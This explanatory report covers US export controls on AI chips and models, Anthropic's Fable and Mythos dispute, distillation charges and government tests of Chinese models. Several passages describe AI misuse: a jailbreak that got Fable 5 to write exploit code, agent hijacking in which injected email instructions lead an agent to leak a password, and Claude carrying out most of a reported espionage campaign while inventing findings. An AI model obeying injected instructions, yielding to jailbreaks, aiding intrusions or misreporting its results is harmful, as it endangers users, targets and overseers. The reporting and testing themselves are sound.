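The 758th chip therefore crosses the line, and most commentators round this to about 750. Newer chips reach it sooner, as National Law Review's estimates show:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
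| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer order 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. A Chinese company that stayed under the new limit could still train a respectable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its 2024 model V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. At that rate, the 758 chips allowed under the new limit would finish the job in about 153 days. But the largest American developers have hundreds of thousands of chips, so a company limited to 758 would fall far behind at the frontier.

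If an American dealer wants to send 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Portugal, only the computing power that covered companies use counts towards the 12 million TPP threshold. The dealer needs no licence if those companies rent 700 of the chips, which provide about 11.1 million TPP, but needs one if they rent 800.

The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The Lisbon office of a Hangzhou company is covered even if all its staff are Portuguese. The rule also covers computing power that a Portuguese company uses to train a model for the Hangzhou company, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These provisions make it harder to avoid the rule by renting computing power through a subsidiary or an intermediary.

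An operator also cannot avoid the controls by dividing work between data centres. BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centers", separate sites that share work over a network as one pool, so 400 chips in Lisbon and 400 in Madrid can count as 800. The link can be digital, with no dedicated cable between the buildings.

The dealer must also know who the data centre's clients are, and BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's own checks on their identity and on who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the dealer knows of a forbidden use unless the dealer resolves the doubt before shipping. The duty continues after delivery. If the data centre had no Chinese clients when the chips arrived and takes on a large one two years later, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the owner needs a licence. Data centres that already serve covered companies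 above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

BIS also issued an interpretation that worried lawyers more than the new limit. Since October 2023 it has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this phrase always covered chips in third countries when a Chinese company was the main remote user, with over half of the computing power. A Chinese company that rented 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s would trigger the 2023 requirement, although it would use less than 12 million TPP. Some rental deals that companies thought were legal may therefore have broken the rules for three years, and BIS advises those involved to report themselves, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

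Recommender systems, which rank products in an online shop or videos on a social network, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement. A Chinese video company can rent thousands of chips in Portugal to choose which clips people see, but it can't use that exemption to generate clips. BIS seems to have targeted general-purpose models and spared a large, ordinary line of business. Katten warns that the exemption may be less secure than it looks, because BIS's introduction to the rule gives operators only 90 days before they need a licence.

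BIS separately requires a licence for shipments to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to forbidden users. Shipments are exempt if the recipient or its parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. When deciding whether to grant a licence, BIS considers how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators, according to a second article in National Law Review (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence rules, Stan wrote in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at factories abroad.

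BIS formally abolished the Diffusion Rule in the same document. The repeal removed the rule's tiers and its control on exporting model weights, so American policy became looser in that respect. Another gap in the new rule is that it governs only exports, so by its terms a Chinese company can still rent computing power inside the United States.

Courts may narrow the rule further. Before issuing it, BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The law firm WilmerHale argued in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that this support suggests BIS doubted it already had that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate did not.

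### Lists of countries and lists of conduct

The D:5 list of countries to which the United States refuses to sell weapons predates concern about AI, and BIS later applied it to computing power. Katten names 24 countries on the list, while others count 22. They include Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic, none of which is likely to train a frontier model. The main alternatives to using the list require the government to make a finding of some kind.

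| List or term | What the government must find | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, in export controls | "Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign policy | Named companies, institutes and people in any country |
| "Foreign adversary", in Commerce's rules on information technology supply chains | A "long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct" significantly adverse to American security | Governments and people that the commerce secretary names |
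| "Country of concern", in the rules on American investment abroad | A comprehensive, long-term state strategy to advance sensitive technologies for military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber uses in ways that threaten American security | Countries on a list |
| Country Group D:5 | An American arms embargo, with no finding about AI | Every company with its headquarters there, under the rule of November 2026 |

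The Entity List comes closest to judging companies by their conduct. A committee from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote, but a listed company can ask to be removed and try to show that it has changed. The committee can also list a company for what it might do in future, so its judgment is partly a prediction.

The definition of a foreign adversary also refers to conduct, but the government applies it mostly by country. Commerce's first list, published in January 2021, named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and one individual, the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Once a government is on the list, Commerce can block technology from any company under that government's jurisdiction or control, even if the company itself has done nothing wrong.

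The United States restricts investment in a country's AI companies based on that country's strategy, which lies somewhere between conduct and intent. President Biden's 2023 order named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The rules forbid Americans to invest in Chinese companies that develop the largest AI models, on the theory that investors bring expertise and contacts as well as money. In December 2025 Congress added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Maduro to the list.

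Other departments keep their own lists. A proposed rule on government purchases of chips lists four "foreign countries of concern" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) and would bar chips from three named Chinese manufacturers, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The Justice Department's rules on bulk personal data cover those four countries plus Cuba and Venezuela, MLex reported in *Ad tracking tools subject to further scrutiny under US bulk data rule*. The same four countries appear on nearly all these lists even though the legal tests differ widely, which suggests that officials usually have particular countries in mind before they apply a test.

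### How the Emirates became a partner

The United States went from suspecting the United Arab Emirates to treating it as a partner, though the country's system of government had not changed. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology firms. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42.

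By then G42 was already cutting its Chinese ties. Its chief executive had said in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware, and by February 2024 its investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on keeping the technology secure, with assurances to both governments.

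The Diffusion Rule still put the Emirates in the middle tier. After Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus there. In November 2025 Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The B300 processor inside each chip has a TPP of 54,000, so 35,000 chips would total 1.89 billion TPP, about 157 times the amount at which renting to Chinese companies now requires a licence.

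G42 changed its conduct in the area Washington cared about most, its relations with China. Money may also have influenced the decision to allow the sale. The Emirates had promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, though the public record doesn't show how much that promise mattered compared with the security assurances. The Emirates' form of government cannot explain the decision, because the country remained a monarchy with little political freedom, and Washington allowed the sale despite its objections to AI surveillance.

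Washington trusts particular Emirati companies more than it trusts the Emirates as a whole. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule also requires a licence for the Emirates, except for transactions that involve only approved entities. A Chinese company can't easily win trust the way G42 did, by giving up its connection to China.

### The quarrel in Washington

People who favour denying China chips argue that compute is the input China would find hardest to replace, and that models trained on American chips will help Chinese hackers and the Chinese army. On this view, rented chips are as dangerous as purchased ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. He also accused the company of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger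 one. The allegation helped prompt the November rule, according to the report that Tom's Hardware relayed. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", as VOA reported in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He argued that if Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they will write their software for Huawei's, and Chinese chipmakers will earn the money to develop their next generation of chips. This argument could be right even though Nvidia would profit if Washington accepted it.

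Much of the disagreement is over whether China would have built its own chip industry anyway. If American sales would have slowed that effort, refusing to sell gives up a long-term advantage for a short-term one. But Beijing was subsidising its chipmakers long before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips even after Washington allowed them. Both facts suggest that sales would have created less dependence on American chips than Nvidia claims. Bessent made a different point about the scarcity of H200 orders. He thought China was building its own range of chips and was "probably many years behind".

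The administration was divided. Treasury wanted tighter controls, and Bessent said publicly in November that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to a Singapore company called Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that every previous BIS rule they had seen was written by the bureau itself.

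Megaspeed rents out computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The departments of Commerce and Justice described the case in a joint statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American agents inspected the company's sites with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over a criminal inquiry. Johnson wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia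 and then perhaps elsewhere.

Huang resigned from Nvidia days before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, thinks this controversy drove the rule. The controversy probably explains the rule's timing better than its substance, because Tom's Hardware had reported before the controversy that Commerce was considering a rule on remote access and might show it to the industry as early as September.

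### Whether the controls slowed China

Smuggling has been substantial, though nobody can measure it well. By August 2024, more than 70 sellers were openly advertising restricted chips on Chinese websites, some promising delivery within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US to patch loopholes that allow China to buy banned AI GPUs*. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor problem or had defeated the embargo.

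Later cases involve newer equipment. In 2026 Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying documents and indicted nine people over servers smuggled to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which are far more powerful than any licensed for Chinese buyers, were also found in a data centre that China Telecom used. Renting probably mattered more than smuggling for large companies because it was open and appeared to be legal, and National Law Review notes that firms had little reason to smuggle chips they could rent.

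The prices and risks that Chinese companies accepted are some evidence that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But Chinese laboratories have kept releasing models that trail the best American ones without falling hopelessly behind. The controls may have delayed these models and made them more expensive. Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese engineers to use each chip more efficiently, which would have recovered part of the loss.

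No one can observe how China would have done without controls, and the controls it faced were never tight. Chinese companies had chips stockpiled from before each new rule, could legally get weaker ones, and for three years seemed to be allowed to rent chips abroad. If Kratsios is right about Kimi K3, controls with these gaps did not prevent a strong model, but that is little evidence of what tight controls would do.

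A tighter embargo depends on governments that Washington does not control. Malaysia's trade ministry promised that the country would "not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", but it was investigating whether re-exporting the chips had broken Malaysian law rather than American law. China's foreign ministry called the new rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised countermeasures, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS has promised to decide each application on its merits, so it could still approve much of the trade it has restricted.

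## Who may use American frontier models

A foreign developer who can't buy or rent American chips may still be able to use the models that run on them. The leading American companies keep their best models on servers they control, and customers send questions and receive answers over the internet. For years the US government largely let the companies decide which foreigners could use their models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models unless they had a licence.

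### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that were using it to defend their own systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block most requests about cybersecurity.

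Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS regularly sends such letters to chip companies about named buyers in China, but had never sent one this broad.

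The order applied to every "foreign person", meaning any organisation incorporated abroad and anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Lutnick made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff now needed a licence to use the model, as did Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

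The order reached much further than its legal basis. Lutnick cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that he applied a rule about those countries to the whole world, and notes that he did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

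Officials and others have since given several accounts of the reason:

- Lutnick's letter gave the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, and did not mention cybersecurity.
- Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.
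- David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also blamed the jailbreak, and said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it.
- One unnamed source told Semafor, for *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos.
- Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported.

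The jailbreak is the best-supported explanation for the order, since the company and the White House both described it and the government dropped the order after Anthropic dealt with it. The Chinese connection has much less support. Hoefer (2026) reports in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that, according to Anthropic, the government never raised it.

The danger posed by the jailbreak is disputed. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the exploit. If so, a Chinese hacker denied access to Fable 5 could have gotten the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the order. Sacks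 described the jailbreak as far more serious, close to a working cyber weapon. The government has not published an assessment that would settle the question.

Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled it a supply chain risk. The retired general Jack Shanahan told Breaking Defense (2026) that the order looked like an "ongoing vendetta" even if the security concern was real. Sacks denied any link to the earlier dispute. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to partners that officials had approved. This suggests that the worry extended beyond Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

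The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which waived the licence requirement for everyone on the list. An Indian engineer at a listed American company could now use a model that an Indian engineer elsewhere could not. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

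By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. None of these publicly known terms concerned the nationality of Fable's users. The dispute was about whether an American company could keep its model safe. Nationality probably came into it because the quickest tool officials had was export law, which applies to foreigners.

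### Whether a conversation is an export

American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights fit this rule fairly well, because whoever has them can run the model. But ordinary users send prompts and get answers back without receiving the weights.

BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as release. The government's best reply is that a rival can use the answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review objects that BIS exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on foreigners inside the country, even though an engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a conversation with a model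 an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority at least plausible. He suggests that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build, for example, tools for cyberattacks. On that theory, the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only by showing that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. He also takes the House's bill on remote access as a sign that existing law does not clearly give the government this power.

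A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. Kessler told Congress that BIS had not needed to consult other departments, and that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to use if they did not voluntarily share new models with the government.

### Anthropic's rule on Chinese owners

Anthropic had been turning away some foreign customers voluntarily. It has long barred use from unsupported regions, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region.

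A start-up in Singapore is therefore excluded if a Shanghai company owns 51 percent of it. At 49 percent it may qualify, unless the Shanghai company controls it in some other way. Indirect ownership is harder to judge. Suppose the Shanghai company owns 70 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of the start-up. Multiplying the shares gives 42 percent, below the limit, yet the majority owner can outvote the others at each step. The US Treasury would treat this as majority ownership under its sanctions rules. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how it would count indirect ownership.

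Anthropic's main reason for excluding Chinese-controlled companies was that Chinese law can compel them to hand over data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their managers prefer. It also feared that they would build products for hostile armed forces, or distil Claude and then compete with American companies. The last reason is commercial as well as strategic, though an executive told the Financial Times that the rule had cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

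OpenAI has restricted access more by location. In July 2024 it began blocking traffic from China to its API, while Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, continued to serve eligible Chinese businesses. Anthropic's ownership test and the June order also cover quite different people.

| User | June 2026 order | Anthropic's ownership rule |
|---|---|---|
| British researcher at a British government institute | Needs a licence | Allowed |
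| Chinese citizen on a work visa at an American company | Needs a licence | Allowed |
| Chinese citizen with permanent residence at an American company | Allowed | Allowed |
| American at a Delaware company that a Hangzhou firm wholly owns | Allowed | Barred |

Critics of the ownership rule object that it applies regardless of what the customer does. A Chinese-owned video game maker in Singapore loses access to Claude, while a company personally owned by a Chinese founder who runs it from the same city may keep it. The rule also gives Chinese laboratories customers they might not otherwise have won. Soon after the announcement, the Beijing developer Zhipu offered to help Claude's users switch to its own models. Jensen Huang makes a similar argument about chips, but customers can switch models in days, whereas building a substitute for Nvidia takes years.

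### Charges of copying

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models and that people linked to it had disguised where their requests came from.

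Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, which it based on IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the matches or the counts.

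The White House adopted the charge in April. In a memorandum to government departments, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models. Beijing rejected the accusation as groundless. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot by name. The three laboratories did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's charges. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation that it built its R1 model by copying OpenAI's. It said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on synthetic text, but that the web pages it collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

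Independent evidence is hard to interpret because DeepSeek's innocent explanation could also account for it. Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported in 2025 that about 74 percent of the R1 texts it tested matched the style of OpenAI's models. Deliberate copying would produce that result, but so might training on web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers. Google reported in February 2026 that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its reasoning, but did not attribute the campaign to a country. That report makes it more believable that large-scale distillation happens, but it doesn't show who did it to Claude.

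The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse, whose models are cheap and often free to download. American companies look further ahead if Chinese progress comes from copying, and Anthropic used its report to argue for keeping the controls on chips. The charges may still be true, since Anthropic can see its own traffic and would harm itself by wrongly naming real researchers. Its interests are a stronger reason to doubt its claims about how much the copying mattered than to doubt that copying took place.

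The number of exchanges with Claude varies too much between laboratories to support a single conclusion about how much they helped. Those attributed to DeepSeek are less than 1 percent of the total, but they are equal in number to about a fifth of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek says it used in a late stage of R1's training, so a carefully chosen set of that size could be useful. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have contributed far more. Neither count shows how well the models would have performed without Claude's answers.

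### An espionage campaign

Distillation breaks a company's terms of service and may narrow the American lead, but it does not directly injure anyone. Anthropic made a more serious accusation in November 2025, when it reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored.

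Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. It also reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which hampered the attackers. Security researchers complained that the company had published no technical evidence that would let others confirm the campaign or who was behind it, and some doubted that the AI had worked so independently. Beijing rejected the accusation of state sponsorship. That accusation therefore depends mainly on the judgement of one company, which had access to the attackers' conversations but also sells AI for cyber defence.

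In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic accused a particular group of particular acts. Anthropic says it noticed the campaign through suspicious activity in September 2025, the same month it tightened its ownership rule. The attackers gained access even though Anthropic had already barred users in China.

### Passports, owners and behaviour

The best argument for excluding people by nationality or ownership is that companies usually detect misuse too late. A spy's first hundred requests may look like an ordinary programmer's, and by the time a company recognises the pattern, the spy may have what he wanted. A company can check a customer's ownership before opening an account. Ownership also affects what the customer might be forced to do later, which the company cannot learn from past good behaviour. Hoefer makes a related point that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread,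 so it may reasonably refuse to wait for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous.

But such tests exclude many harmless people, and determined attackers can easily evade them. Suppose a model has 100 million foreign users, of whom 900 are dangerous. A ban on foreigners excludes about 111,000 people for each dangerous one. If nine in ten of the dangerous users return with false accounts, the ban stops only 90 of them and excludes about 1.1 million people for each one it stops. These numbers are invented, but the 24,000 fraudulent Anthropic accounts suggest that large-scale evasion is realistic. A government might still accept such a ratio if a single attacker could bring down a power grid.

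Nationality is a worse test than ownership for deciding who may use American models. The June order treated a British safety tester and a Chinese intelligence officer alike, and covered foreign engineers whom Anthropic might have needed to repair the flaw. Rozenshtein warns that lasting controls of this kind would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on. Majority ownership by a Chinese company is a narrower test and more clearly connected to the feared harm, because a parent company can direct its subsidiary and Beijing can put pressure on the parent. However, such ownership is little evidence of whether Beijing will ever apply that pressure.

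Chips, unlike online models, have serial numbers and pass through customs. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where such physical chokepoints exist. An online model has one chokepoint, the developer's servers, where the company can see every request. Screening customers by their conduct relies on this access, but it makes the company responsible for deciding which customers are dangerous. Reddie points out that companies' commercial incentives do not always match the public interest. Companies would also have to watch their customers closely. Anthropic already keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and says the policy has hurt it with customers.

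## Tests and bans of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Unlike Anthropic, DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models, and the company cannot see those users or cut them off. DeepSeek also runs its own app and website, which became popular worldwide after the release of its R1 model in January 2025. Within about two weeks, Italy, Taiwan, Texas and Australia had restricted DeepSeek. The US government published its first measurements of the models eight months later.

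### What the bans were for

Public debate about Chinese models runs together three dangers, which call for different remedies.

- The app sends users' questions and documents to servers in China, where the authorities could demand them. A hospital that downloads the model and runs it on its own machines avoids this.
- A model with weak safeguards may help criminals, or may obey an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. This danger comes with the download, wherever the model runs.
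- A capable model makes China, and anyone else who runs it, more powerful. Good safeguards don't remove this danger, because the Chinese government could have a version without them.

The early bans mostly addressed the first danger.

| Government | Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 30 January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | They had explained their handling of personal data inadequately and denied that European law applied to them |
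| Taiwan, 31 January | The digital ministry told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek | Data could cross the border and leak |
| Texas, 31 January | The governor banned DeepSeek and some Chinese social media apps from state devices | The Chinese Communist Party could use apps that harvest data to infiltrate critical infrastructure |
| Australia, 4 February | The Home Affairs department ordered DeepSeek off government systems and devices | It posed an unacceptable security risk |

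Italy's order is the weakest evidence that a state judged DeepSeek a security threat. The same authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, also over personal data, so it was applying privacy law to DeepSeek much as it had to an American company. Taiwan and Texas objected to DeepSeek partly because it was Chinese. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said his government had considered the risk, not the country of origin, though the risk that a foreign state will demand data depends a good deal on which state it is.

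Private citizens in all four places could still download R1 and run it at home. A government can bar its own officials from using a model, but that doesn't stop a hacker abroad who has a copy from using it. The Trump administration has considered measures aimed at businesses. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models to customers, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*. He also threatened sanctions over distillation. Disclosure would help customers who worry about where data goes or how easily someone can manipulate the model, but it would not reduce the model's capabilities.

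### The first American tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main office for testing commercial AI. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI published its first results on 30 September in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

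The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more. In scores CAISI published that December, the gap varied widely by subject. GPT-5 scored 73.5 to V3.1's 40 on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, while Opus 4 scored 90.2 to V3.1's 89 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

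CAISI tested safeguards in two ways, starting with hijacking, in which an attacker slips instructions into material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. An agent sorting a user's email, for example, might open a message telling it to forward the user's password. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The rate of hijacking can't be worked out from the ratio alone, since failure rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%.

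The other test measured compliance with overtly malicious requests. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of them, while the American models answered 8 percent. Hijacking mainly endangers the person who relies on the agent, but answering malicious requests endangers third parties, whom a government cannot protect by telling its own staff to use a different model.

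CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. The rate seems to vary a lot by language. When CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English.

None of CAISI's main findings concerned data sent to China, the danger that prompted most of the bans. Commerce Secretary Lutnick nevertheless said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that its weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That is a sensible warning to customers. But if DeepSeek's models are weak, they also do less to strengthen China, so his argument is a better reason to buy American AI than to fear Chinese capability.

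### Eight months behind, or two

NIST published CAISI's next report on a Chinese model, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, in December 2025. It rated the model the most capable from China so far, but only modestly better than V3.1. Adoption was low, with first-month downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at 10 percent of R1's over the same period and under 5 percent of gpt-oss's.

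A larger advance came with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, CAISI put it about eight months behind the American frontier. To reach a single figure, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, which estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

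Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 12.5 times as high (3 to the power of 2.3). If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI found that, among American models, V4 most resembled GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

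DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Both estimates can come from honest scores on different tests.

| Test (percent of tasks solved) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025, competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 81 | 79 | 74 |
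| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |

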